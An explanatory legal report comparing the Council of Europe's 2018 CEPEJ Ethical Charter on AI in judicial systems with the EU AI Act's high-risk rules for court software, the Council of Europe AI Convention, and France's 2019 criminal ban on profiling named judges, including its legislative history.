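# The CEPEJ Ethical Charter and the rules on AI in courts: the EU AI Act, France's judge-profiling ban, UNESCO and national guidance

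## What does the CEPEJ Charter say, and what legal force does it have?

Courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to search case law, transcribe hearings, remove names from judgments and route incoming cases. Some software also estimates how a court will rule or how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In December 2018 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems (the Charter), the first European statement of principles for such tools. Binding law came later, when France banned the profiling of named judges in 2019 and the European Union passed its AI Act, which covers some court software, in 2024. UNESCO and several national judiciaries have also issued guidance. Whether the Charter influenced any of these texts depends partly on what it says and what authority it has.

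### The Council of Europe, the CEPEJ and soft law

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. It is separate from the EU and cannot legislate for its members. It drafts treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees everyone the right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal.

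The AI Act is an EU regulation, which means it applies directly in every EU member state without a national statute, and national courts must enforce it. The CEPEJ cannot make such laws. It advises its member states on how their courts work, and much of its output is practical, such as guides to managing court time and weighting cases by the work they require. EU institutions are only observers in its working group on cyberjustice and AI, according to the membership list in the CEPEJ's *Cyberjustice and AI*.

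Oberto (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities*, places the Charter among "soft law rules". Official bodies adopt such rules to guide conduct, but the rules create no enforceable legal duty. A court administration that disregards the Charter therefore breaks no law, unless it also breaks a binding rule that the Charter repeats, above all Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A litigant may then sue under Article 6.

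### The five principles

The CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) sets out five principles in five pages. It is addressed to companies and public bodies that design or deploy tools for processing judicial decisions and data, and to the officials who legislate for, audit or use such tools.

The Charter's first principle is respect for fundamental rights. Data processing must serve clear purposes and comply with the European Convention on Human Rights and the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108. A tool that resolves disputes, helps a judge decide or guides the public must not undermine access to a judge or the right to a fair trial. The CEPEJ specifically mentions two parts of a fair trial, equality of arms (neither side argues its case at a substantial disadvantage) and the adversarial process (each side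 can see and answer what the other puts before the court). Designers should build in these protections from the design and learning phases onwards. Under this approach, which the CEPEJ calls "human-rights-by-design", the designer makes the ethical choice instead of leaving it to the user.

The Charter includes a principle of non-discrimination because statistical software can reveal discrimination already present in its data and then repeat it. Public bodies and companies must ensure that their methods neither reproduce nor aggravate this discrimination. They should take particular care with data on characteristics such as ethnic origin, socio-economic background, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. Where they find discrimination, they should consider ways to limit or neutralise it. The CEPEJ also encourages using machine learning to combat discrimination.

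On quality and security, the Charter says that judgments used in a learning system should come from certified sources and that nobody should modify them before the system has learned from them. The whole process must be traceable, so that an inspector can confirm that no decision changed in content or meaning. The heading uses the phrase "intangible data", apparently in the French sense of data that no one may touch. Models should be stored and run in secure environments, and designers should be able to draw on the expertise of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and social scientists.

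In its principle on transparency, impartiality and fairness, the CEPEJ calls for a balance between the owner's intellectual property and the need to see how a tool works, where the tool may have legal consequences or significantly affect people's lives. Full technical transparency, with open source code and documentation, is the first option, but trade secrets sometimes prevent it. A supplier could instead explain in plain language how the system produces its results, how well it performs and what the risks of error are. The principle's heading includes the words "authorise external audits", but the text beneath it makes audits optional, since independent authorities or experts "could" certify and audit the methods.

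Under the fifth principle, "under user control", judges and other professionals should be able at any moment to review the decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from that result in view of the particular case. Litigants must be told in clear language whether a solution that an AI tool offers is binding, what other options they have, and that they have a right to legal advice and to a court. They must also be told if AI processes their case before or during the proceedings, and they must have the right to object, so that a court within the meaning of Article 6 hears the case directly.

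That right to object is the most specific entitlement in the Charter, and it goes beyond the wording of Article 6, which does not mention software. It is also very broad. The CEPEJ set no threshold of importance, so "any prior processing", read literally, would include a program that merely sorts incoming claims by subject. The CEPEJ also did not specify how a litigant objects, to whom, or by when. A state that wanted to honour the right would have to write those rules itself, and without them a litigant could not rely on the Charter alone.

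### The expert study in Appendix I

Appendices make up most of the published volume. Appendix I, a study of AI in judicial systems, takes up about fifty pages. Its main authors were Xavier Ronsin, first president of the Court of Appeal of Rennes, and Vasileios Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London. Agnès Maîtrepierre, a French judge, also contributed, and five other experts helped refine it.

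Both main authors had a close connection to the software they were assessing. Ronsin's court in Rennes and the Court of Appeal of Douai had spent three months in 2017 testing a program sold as "predictive". Lampos had co-authored a 2016 experiment on predicting the outcomes of 584 European Court of Human Rights decisions from their text. In their study, both were wary of such products. They found that judges in Council of Europe states did not use predictive software in their daily work, and that private companies were largely behind the push for it. Those companies' customers were mostly insurers, lawyers and legal services. They also feared that a statistical average of past awards could become a standard that no legislature or court had approved.

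The study does not have the same standing as the principles. In the introduction, the CEPEJ "formally adopts the 5 fundamental principles" and calls those principles the Charter. The cover records the adoption of the whole document, but the 2019 printed edition carries a notice that the opinions in it are the authors' responsibility and do not necessarily reflect Council of Europe policy. This matters when later writers cite "the Charter" for a statement that only the experts made, such as Ronsin and Lampos's advice on judges' names in public databases. Another example is their view that "merely adopting a legislative or regulatory framework for AI seems vain" because digital technology crosses borders, a view they expressed less than three years before the European Commission proposed such a framework.

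### Four categories of use

Appendix II has no named authors and is presented as an annex to the Charter. In it, the CEPEJ applies the Charter's principles to particular kinds of software and sorts these kinds by how strongly it would encourage their use.

| Category | Uses |
|---|---|
| Encouraged | Case-law search; chatbots and document templates that help people find the law; analysis of court activity data, for example to forecast staff and budgets |
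| Possible, with considerable methodological precautions | Compensation scales in some civil disputes; support for out-of-court settlement; online dispute resolution; locating where crimes take place |
| Only after further scientific study | Judge profiling; anticipating court decisions |
| Most extreme reservations | Profiling individuals in criminal cases; binding judges to the mass of earlier decisions (a "quantity-based norm") |

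Compensation scales are one use for which the CEPEJ asks for precautions. If courts in one region award more on average for the same injury than courts in another, the cause may lie in the region rather than in its judges. A program that averages every judgment cannot separate these causes unless someone has identified all the factors behind the awards, so the CEPEJ makes a relevant sample of decisions an essential prerequisite. For online dispute resolution, the CEPEJ says that a platform should tell people whether a human takes part and should not present itself as a court, and that review by a real court should always be possible.

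The same statistical objection applies to judge profiling, which means analysing a named judge's decisions to describe, compare or predict how that judge rules. The CEPEJ expected the figures to reflect outside factors, such as poverty in the district, more than bias. It called profiling pointless where several judges decide together and none may publish a dissent. It was willing, however, to encourage giving judges an analysis of their own work for their exclusive use. It also objected that trying to anticipate decisions by counting groups of words does not uncover the legal reasons for a judgment, and it pointed out that the experiment Lampos had worked on was more accurate with the facts of a case than with the law. That criticism concerns the word-frequency methods of 2016, and current language models work differently. But with any method, a system's forecast may not track the court's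 reasons.

Its harshest comments concern risk scores for individual defendants. The CEPEJ cited COMPAS in the United States and HART in the United Kingdom, along with criticism of them by the newsroom ProPublica and the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and concluded that such systems had unfairly counted against African-American defendants. It still left room for software that only gathers information faster for a probation officer to assess. The one practice it rejected outright is the quantity-based norm, under which a judge would receive the content of all other judges' decisions and have to follow the majority. It rejected this norm, reasoning that the number of earlier decisions cannot replace the law.

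### The application clause

A short passage headed "Application of the Charter" says that public and private actors should apply, monitor and evaluate the principles regularly. The Charter calls it "desirable" for them to review their own record, explain where appropriate why they have not followed a principle or have followed it only in part, and include a plan to correct this. Independent authorities "could" periodically assess how widely the principles have been adopted and propose improvements as technology changes.

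Company law has a similar device, "comply or explain", under which a listed company must either follow a code or publish its reasons for departing from it. Investors read the explanation, and a stock exchange or regulator can require one. The CEPEJ, by contrast, set no deadline for a review and named no one to read it and no authority to require it. A court or supplier that never writes one faces no sanction. In a note issued when the Charter was adopted, the secretariat of the CEPEJ (2018) expressed the hope that the principles would become "a concrete reference point" for the professions and for politicians.

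### From certification to a questionnaire

Two years later the CEPEJ considered certifying products to make the market follow the principles more closely. It commissioned a feasibility study from Matthieu Quiniou, a Paris barrister and academic, and adopted the study in December 2020. In *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*, Quiniou (2020) turned each principle into indicators that an assessor could check. He compared certification by the software publishers themselves, by the CEPEJ or a linked institute, by approved outside bodies, and by a mixture of these. He also outlined a certification department modelled on the Council of Europe's department for certifying pharmaceutical substances. Because a learning system can change after its approval, he proposed a software plug-in to keep monitoring it.

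None of this happened. When a roadmap for a label reached the CEPEJ's plenary in June 2021, the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act, which would require certification procedures for high-risk uses, including uses in justice. After discussions with the Commission, the CEPEJ postponed its decision. In December the CEPEJ (2021) gave up the "fully-fledged labelling initiative" and chose an assessment tool, a pilot project, an advisory board, a public register of AI systems in justice, and training. In the same document it conceded that awareness of the Charter "alone is not sufficient for its actual application".

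The CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025) is a 29-item questionnaire for court administration staff who buy software or supervise its development. They fill it in before acquiring or building a system, or ask the supplier to do so as part of a tender. The tool dates from December 2023, and the CEPEJ revised it in June 2025.

Question 9, for example, is whether software that resolves disputes online, predicts outcomes or supports decisions can systematically give justified legal grounds for its output. If software meant to help judges decide cannot do this, the court administration should check that the judges have been clearly told so. If software meant to make decisions itself cannot do it, the form returns its strongest warning: "you should reconsider deploying this AI system."

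The questionnaire is far more usable than the principle behind it, and on some points stricter. Source code that nobody can audit draws the same warning if the system is likely to infringe the right to a fair trial, whereas the 2018 Charter said only that experts "could" carry out outside audits. Judge profiling, once a subject for further study, is now listed as a risk to reduce, for instance by anonymising data about the judge. However, the questionnaire is voluntary. The CEPEJ recommends that a supervisory group discuss the completed form, but an administration can ignore every warning and still deploy the system. In December 2025 the CEPEJ added separate guidelines on generative AI for courts, which are also soft law.

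### The binding treaty: the Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe's binding text on AI is a separate document, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (treaty number CETS 225), which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It covers AI across the public sector and requires states to address the risks from private companies, but it excludes national defence. The Convention uses "shall" (Council of Europe, 2024), whereas the Charter uses "should" and "could". Each party must adopt measures that seek to keep AI from undermining judicial independence and access to justice. When a system has significant effects on human rights, each party must also make sure that the people affected can get enough information to contest a decision that rests substantially on it. The preamble cites human rights treaties and does not mention the Charter, but one would not expect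 a list of treaties to include soft law.

The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). By October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Dutch government Treaty Database). The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors through the AI Act.

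## How do the AI Act's high-risk rules for courts compare with the Charter?

The AI Act covers much of the software that the CEPEJ had in mind in 2018, and authorities can enforce it. It bans a few uses of AI and allows high-risk systems only if the provider (the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name) and the deployer (the body that uses it, such as a court) meet certain requirements. The Act imposes few or no duties for most other software, so a court's duties under it depend largely on whether a program counts as high-risk.

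### Which court software is high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a), in the copy of *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, gives the risks of bias, error and opacity as the reasons for the rule. AI may support a judge, according to the recital, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The recital excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect justice in individual cases from the high-risk category, and it includes dispute resolution only where the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves.

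Courts buying software can find the further detail they need in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not law, but supervisory authorities will use them as a starting point, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* by the software vendor Secure Privacy. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission, which still lists the text as a draft, has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

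Under the guidelines, programs that draft judgments are high-risk, as are those that draft small-claims decisions or payment orders from templates, even where nobody disputes the debt. A search engine that lets a judge look up case law by keyword or by area of law, such as family maintenance, falls outside point 8(a). But a program that analyses the facts of the case, picks the relevant precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk.

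The European Commission reads point 8(a) as covering tools that do either research or application, although the text joins the two with "and", so a supplier could argue that a tool must do both. The Commission also says that a supplier cannot avoid high-risk status just by requiring a judge to check the output. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that status. The Act therefore has a counterpart to the Charter's principle of user control, but only for high-risk systems.

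Transcription falls outside point 8(a), even when the software separates speakers, corrects legal terms and produces a text that becomes part of the case file. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but it does not regard recording testimony as interpreting it. The software could fall within the point if it also selected the key arguments. Anonymising judgments, checking court fees and assigning cases to judges by specialisation, workload or holiday schedule also fall outside. An assignment program could fall within the point if it also assessed whether the court had jurisdiction or whether a panel should hear the case.

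Some systems fall within point 8(a) but escape high-risk status under the Article 6(3) exemption, because they do not materially influence decisions. A system qualifies if it is meant to do any one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
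- prepare for an assessment.

A program that sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance, can qualify for this exemption. It loses the exemption if it goes beyond purely technical checks and recommends whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation. A program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft has missed can also qualify, as long as it does not suggest the answers. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

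Providers decide for themselves whether a system meets a condition for exemption. They must still register an exempted system in an EU database, though the 2026 amendments reduced the information required, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

### The Charter's categories and the Act's

The CEPEJ gave heavy weight to the reliability of the method when it ranked uses of AI. The Act classifies a system mainly by how close it comes to the decision in an individual case, so the results often differ.

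| Use | Charter's category | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Case-law search | Encouraged | Outside point 8(a) for keyword search; exempt for a public database with natural-language search and summaries; high-risk if the system picks precedents from the facts |
| Chatbot that informs the public about procedure | Encouraged | Outside point 8(a) |
| Online dispute resolution | Possible, with considerable precautions | High-risk if the system helps interpret or apply the law and the outcome has legal effects |
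| Anticipating court decisions | Only after further scientific study | High-risk if meant for a judge deciding a case; outside point 8(a) if meant for lawyers or insurers |
| Profiling individuals in criminal cases | Most extreme reservations | Banned if a crime prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits; otherwise high-risk |
| Binding judges to the mass of earlier decisions | Most extreme reservations | No specific ban; a tool that proposed the majority's answer would be high-risk |

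The Commission's court examples do not cover forecasting outcomes or binding judges to earlier decisions, so the entries for those two uses are inferences from the wording of point 8(a).

The Charter and the Act differ most on whether judges may be bound by a program's output. The CEPEJ rejected this outright, whereas the Act does not specifically prohibit it. A state that forced judges to follow a program's count of past rulings would conflict with recital 61 of the Act and, more importantly, with the right to an independent tribunal under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The high-risk rules alone would only require the program to be well documented and properly overseen.

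The line between exempt and high-risk case-law search is also less clear than the table suggests. In its draft guidelines, the Commission exempts a public database that summarises decisions and search results, but it also says that a system that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises a text is likely to be high-risk. The intended distinction seems to be whether the summary is tied to a particular dispute, but the draft does not make this explicit.

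### A tool for repetitive cases

One of the European Commission's examples is a tool for courts that receive many near-identical cases, such as thousands of claims over delayed flights. The tool extracts the relevant facts from each claim and groups claims with the same pattern. It then searches past decisions for similar cases and recurring lines of legal reasoning. Finally, it suggests passages for the judgment based on how the similar cases ended.

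The first function could be exempt on its own, as a preparatory task. But the Commission classifies the whole tool as high-risk, because the functions' combined outputs may materially influence the judgment. The rule is meant to stop suppliers from splitting a high-risk product into modules that look harmless, and it also covers AI agents that work together through linked actions. A module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure the outputs that influence the case.

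The Charter has no such rule, and each function would be classified differently under its categories. Searching past decisions is an encouraged use. Appendix II has no obvious category for grouping claims by their facts, though this resembles the sorting of cases that the CEPEJ treated as useful court management. Suggesting text from past outcomes comes close to anticipating decisions, a use the CEPEJ wanted researchers to study further. If the court then expected its judges to accept the suggestions, the tool would approach the quantity-based norm.

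The Act is easier to apply here for a court choosing software, because the court needs one classification for the product it is buying. The Charter is more useful for locating the problem, because it directs attention to the last function and to whether similar past outcomes had legal reasons that also apply to the new claim.

### Risk scores in criminal cases

The CEPEJ most strongly criticised software, such as COMPAS, that scores defendants. EU law now bans some of these tools. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview *AI Act*. It does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to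 the crime.

Tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending on a wider basis fall under Annex III, point 6(d). Point 6 concerns law enforcement, but the European Commission counts criminal courts as both judicial and law enforcement authorities, so a score meant for a judge deciding on bail or a sentence would be covered. High-risk status does not make such a tool lawful where other EU or national law forbids it. Because the Article 6(3) exemption does not cover profiling, a supplier could hardly escape high-risk status by calling a personal risk score preparatory.

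The ban is therefore stricter than the Charter on one narrow practice and more permissive on the rest. The CEPEJ objected mainly to discriminatory results. A score that also drew on a verified criminal record could legally produce such results, although its provider would then have to check for bias and correct it.

### What must providers and courts do?

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in human oversight and monitor the system once it is in use. Article 26 requires a court that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people. The court must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them, which matches part of the Charter's fifth principle. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first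 using such a system.

No outsider has to check any of this before the system reaches a court. Under Article 43, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III assess their own compliance, without a notified body (an approved outside assessor). *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to verify its own quality management, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and check its design and development process. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left this arrangement in place. Its recital 43 confirms that, within Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor. The Commission could extend outside assessment to court software by a further legal act.

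Neither the CEPEJ nor the EU now requires an independent check before a court starts using an AI system. The Charter left outside audits optional, and the CEPEJ later gave up its plan for a full label in view of the Act's own certification procedures. For court software, the Act's procedure is self-assessment.

The Act does provide for supervision afterwards. Article 74 requires member states to assign supervision of AI systems used in courts to their data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions. Supervision must not affect judicial independence or interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity, so an authority could investigate a supplier's records but could not tell a judge how to weigh the program's output. Since the 2026 amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can obtain documents through the supervisory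 authority when they need them for their work. The Charter gives nobody comparable powers of supervision or access to documents.

### Software for lawyers and insurers

The Charter also addresses private companies, but point 8(a) does not cover the insurers and lawyers who were among the main customers for predictive software in 2018. The European Commission says systems meant for parties and their lawyers fall outside point 8(a) because a party does not act on behalf of a court. A court-appointed psychologist may count as acting on the court's behalf, but an expert hired by one party does not.

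Private suppliers are still subject to the Act when they sell to courts. But an insurer does not use a high-risk system under point 8(a) when it bases a settlement offer on a software forecast of what an injured person would win at trial. The injured person may have no such forecast. The Charter's concern with equality of arms applies directly to that imbalance, but the Charter gives the injured person no enforceable rights.

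Under the AI Act, high-risk status depends on the purpose the provider intends, so a general-purpose chatbot sold for office work does not become high-risk just because a judge asks it about a case. A court administration that turned the chatbot into a tool for drafting judgments could become its provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties. It is less clear how the Act applies to an individual judge who pastes in a case file without permission. The Charter's principles apply to how the chatbot is used, whatever its provider intended.

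### An objection or an explanation

Under the Charter, a litigant should be able to object to AI processing and have a court hear the case directly. Article 86 of the AI Act instead lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision is based on a high-risk system's output, has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national law can restrict the right.

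A party can use the Charter's right to object before the judgment, which changes who or what handles the case. The explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act comes afterwards and leaves the judgment standing, though it may give the losing party grounds for an appeal. The right to object also extends much further, even to a program that only sorts claims by type. Article 86 gives no right to an explanation of that program's output because the program is exempt from high-risk status.

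That breadth may make a legislature hesitate to copy the Charter. If people could object at every stage, courts would need to keep a manual version of each routine task. Article 86 is narrower but easier to comply with, since judges already give reasons and would mainly need to add an explanation of the software's role.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Union moved the date for the systems in Annex III, including court software, to 2 December 2027. It blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The standards matter because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.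 By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

A system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt from the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. If a supplier has lawfully sold one copy by then, it can keep selling that design unchanged. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A court that installs a drafting tool in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the requirements apply. This delay does not cover the ban on certain crime predictions, which already applies.

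### Did the Charter influence the Act?

The AI Act's provisions on courts, point 8(a) and recital 61, do not mention the CEPEJ Charter. The European Commission's draft guidelines do not cite it in their discussion of courts either, although the footnotes there refer to several judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In the guidelines, "the Charter" means the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The Act and the Charter both address bias and opacity, leave the decision to a human judge, and treat help for the public and routine court work more leniently than help with judging. These similarities don't show that the Act borrowed from the Charter, because lawmakers could have reached all of them from the right to a fair trial, which the EU and the Council of Europe each protect in their own law. The Charter's more unusual ideas would be better evidence of borrowing, but the Act does not adopt the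 Charter's right to object, its category of uses that need further research or its rejection of the quantity-based norm. The Act's main tools, such as conformity assessment, harmonised standards and market surveillance, come from EU product safety law.

Officials in Brussels knew of the CEPEJ's work by 2021, when they discussed the proposed label with it. The Charter may have influenced their thinking in ways the Act's wording does not show. The Act's court rules resemble the Charter, but the texts alone do not show that the rules derive from it.

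The AI Act's influence on the CEPEJ is easier to document than the reverse. The Commission's proposal for the Act led the CEPEJ to reconsider its label. The CEPEJ's December 2025 guidelines on generative AI for courts offer the Act's prohibitions as an illustration for countries outside the EU. These countries include nineteen Council of Europe states, whose courts now receive the EU's list of banned practices as non-binding advice.

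## Did the Charter lead to France's ban on profiling judges?

French deputies had drafted the ban on profiling judges, in almost its final wording, before the CEPEJ adopted the Charter. On 23 March 2019, less than four months after the adoption, France made such profiling a crime. The deputies were settling a French argument about judges' names that had begun in 2016. The Charter's expert study, co-written by the French judge Xavier Ronsin, drew on the same argument.

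### What Article 33 forbids

Article 33 of Law 2019-222 regulates open data for court decisions, which means publishing them in bulk in a form that software can process. It prohibits anyone from reusing the identity data of magistrates or court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed ("réelles ou supposées") professional practices. The French text appears in the Conseil d'Etat's *Concours interne de recrutement d'attachés d'administration de l'Etat* (2020), an exam dossier from France's highest administrative court. "Magistrates" includes public prosecutors as well as judges, but the ban does not protect lawyers.

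Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, the same penalty as for collecting personal data unfairly. The ban covers effects as well as purposes, so a company can break it if its product ends up comparing judges, even if the product was built for another purpose.

Judges' names stay in published decisions unless disclosure would threaten the safety or privacy of the judge or people close to them, so anyone can still look up who decided a case. A company can also compare courts or types of case, for instance average injury compensation in Lyon and Lille, and it can forecast outcomes as long as it leaves out the judges' identities. It is less clear whether the ban applies to figures for a small court where one judge hears all the cases of a certain type, because a figure for the court is also a figure for the judge.

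The ban does not mention AI or automation, so its wording also covers a hand-compiled table of named judges. The ban does not stop lawyers from remembering how a local judge tends to rule.

### What the Charter's authors proposed

In Appendix II the CEPEJ left judge profiling for further study, except as a private aid for the judge concerned. Ronsin and his co-author, Lampos, discussed the question at more length in the CEPEJ's expert study. They noted that lawyers have long compared judges from experience and think knowing the judge is sometimes almost as important as knowing the law. Software might do this far better, but it would be expensive, and firms without it would be at a disadvantage. Ronsin and Lampos also feared more forum shopping, in which a claimant picks the court most likely to rule in their favour. Claimants in French press and privacy cases had already been choosing courts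 known for high damages.

Ronsin and Lampos distinguished between naming judges in individual judgments and naming them in a downloadable database. The name on a judgment lets the parties check that the judge was impartial and lawfully appointed. They argued that names in a database do little for that purpose, because most citizens cannot make sense of bulk data. They suggested a "simple precautionary principle", under which a state would consider, for each type of case and level of court, whether publishing names in such a database was worthwhile. They expected the answer to vary between countries. In Switzerland, for example, judges face election, so publication helps to hold them to account.

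The expert study would restrict the data that courts release, whereas the French law restricts what people do with it. Removing judges' names before publication works even against users abroad and doesn't require a prosecutor to discover misuse, but it also keeps the names from researchers and the public. Article 33 leaves the names visible to everyone and relies on the threat of punishment, which is hard to carry out against a foreign company or a law firm that profiles judges privately.

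One example in the study is closer to the French approach. The European Court of Human Rights lets users search its judgments by judge, but its database does not allow statistics on a particular judge. Ronsin and Lampos described this as one court's practice and did not propose making it law.

### Where the wording came from

In October 2016 the French parliament ordered the free publication of court decisions in bulk, but did not settle what should happen to judges' names. That year two developers built SupraLegem, a website that let users compare administrative judges' decisions, including those in immigration cases decided by a single judge. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, one of the developers, pommedeterresautee, recalls that they built it for tax research and never meant to score judges. Judges' unions nevertheless cited the site as a warning when they gave evidence to an official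 mission on open data, led by the law professor Loïc Cadiet.

The mission's findings appeared in the Ministère de la Justice's *L'open data des décisions de justice* (2017), more than a year before the Charter. The members agreed on twenty recommendations but not on whether published decisions should include judges' names, so they set out the arguments on both sides. The first president of the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, wanted to keep the names, as did the National Bar Council and the heads of the courts of appeal. The vice-president of the Conseil d'Etat, speaking for the administrative courts, wanted to remove them.

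Parliament was divided as well. The Senate wanted to prevent any risk of someone identifying a judge from published decisions. The law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, objected that courts would have to delete whole passages, and it chose to hide judges' details only where safety or privacy was at risk. On 3 November 2018, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) proposed *Amendement n° CL725*, which would have banned all reuse of judges' names, but they withdrew it. Twelve days later, Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) proposed *Amendement n° 1425*, which limited the ban to the four purposes now in the law. The final version differs from it only in its term for registry staff.

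The amendment is dated 15 November, before the CEPEJ's plenary meeting opened on 3 December. Terlier and his fellow deputies could have seen a draft of the Charter, since the CEPEJ had begun surveying member states in April, but nothing in their statement of reasons suggests that they had. They presented the ban as a safeguard needed once judges' names stayed in open data. Neither they nor the Constitutional Council, in its reasoning on the ban, mentioned the CEPEJ.

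The justice ministry linked the ban to the Cadiet mission's twentieth recommendation, and did not mention the CEPEJ, in a reply to a deputy published by the Assemblée nationale. Even that link is loose, because the recommendation called for transparent algorithms, light public supervision and independent certification of predictive software, and did not suggest making judge profiling a crime. In December 2019, a year after the Charter, the ministry answered a senator's question about the same kind of software. It listed the ban among France's legal safeguards and again did not mention the CEPEJ.

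There is better evidence that the French debate influenced the Charter. In their study, Ronsin and Lampos discussed the Cadiet mission by name and cited an article by Éloi Buat-Ménard and Paolo Giambiasi, who had both worked on it. The CEPEJ's idea that independent experts could certify and audit software resembles the mission's twentieth recommendation. Ronsin and Lampos also repeated a fear recorded in the mission's report, that people would combine judges' names with other data to guess at their political or religious views and destabilise the courts. Their account of the mission was inexact, though, because they wrote that it favoured publishing names only for certain types of case, whereas Cadiet had told the minister that its members could not agree on a recommendation.

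### The case for and against the ban

Supporters of the ban worry about pressure on judges. Jean-Marc Sauvé, then vice-president of the Conseil d'Etat, warned in February 2018 that judges under mass surveillance by software might side with the majority of their colleagues for safety. Critics could also use a judge's record to demand that the judge withdraw from a case, or to campaign against them.

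The statistics may also mislead. Jacques-Henri Stahl, in a 2019 article that the Conseil d'Etat included in its dossier, pointed out that the president of a chamber in an administrative court signs the orders rejecting inadmissible claims. A program that counted signatures would make the president look harsher than the other judges, even though signing these orders is part of the job. In cases that a panel decides, the secrecy of deliberations hides how each judge voted. These objections are weaker for cases with a single judge, such as many of the immigration cases on SupraLegem. There, a large difference between judges with similar caseloads could reflect a real difference in how they decide.

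Opponents of removing judges' names argued that judges rule in the name of the French people and must answer to them. They cited Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to hold public officials to account. The same argument applies to the profiling ban, since a citizen who reads judgments one at a time can learn little about a judge's overall record. Terlier and colleagues gave the example of a ranking that showed a judge ruling for women more often than for men. If the figures were sound, they could be evidence of discrimination, which the Charter encourages people to combat with machine learning. Article 33 has no exception for researchers or journalists who want to test for such discrimination.

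Supporters and opponents of the ban can both appeal to equality between the parties. A lawyer who appears in the same court every week knows its judges, while a newcomer or a person without a lawyer does not. A cheap public tool would narrow that gap, so the ban preserves it. Ronsin and Lampos assumed that the tools would be expensive and would therefore widen the gap. That assumption was reasonable in 2018, but it is weaker now that general-purpose AI systems can analyse many judgments cheaply.

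When the Constitutional Council reviewed the law before it came into force, challengers argued that the ban treated litigants unequally and upset the balance between the parties to a case. The Council rejected both arguments in decision 2019-778 DC of 21 March 2019, reproduced by the Conseil d'Etat. It reasoned that parliament wanted to prevent profiling that could lead to pressure on judges or to strategic choices of court, and so distort the working of justice. It added that the ban breached no other constitutional requirement, but it did not discuss research or press freedom. It approved only the sentence that contains the ban, and its reasoning did not cover the next sentence, on penalties. The Council therefore did not decide whether five years in prison is a proportionate penalty for publishing accurate statistics.

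### Prosecutions and the 2025 proposals

In February 2025 the justice minister asked a working group led by Daniel Ludet, an honorary judge of the Cour de cassation, whether the 2019 arrangement still worked. In the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), the group described the ban and its penalties but mentioned no prosecution in its account of the current rules. That could mean that the ban deters companies, or that any profiling happens unseen inside law firms. In a later amendment, some deputies in the Assemblée nationale asked for a report on the open data rules and warned that private companies might identify and rate judges.

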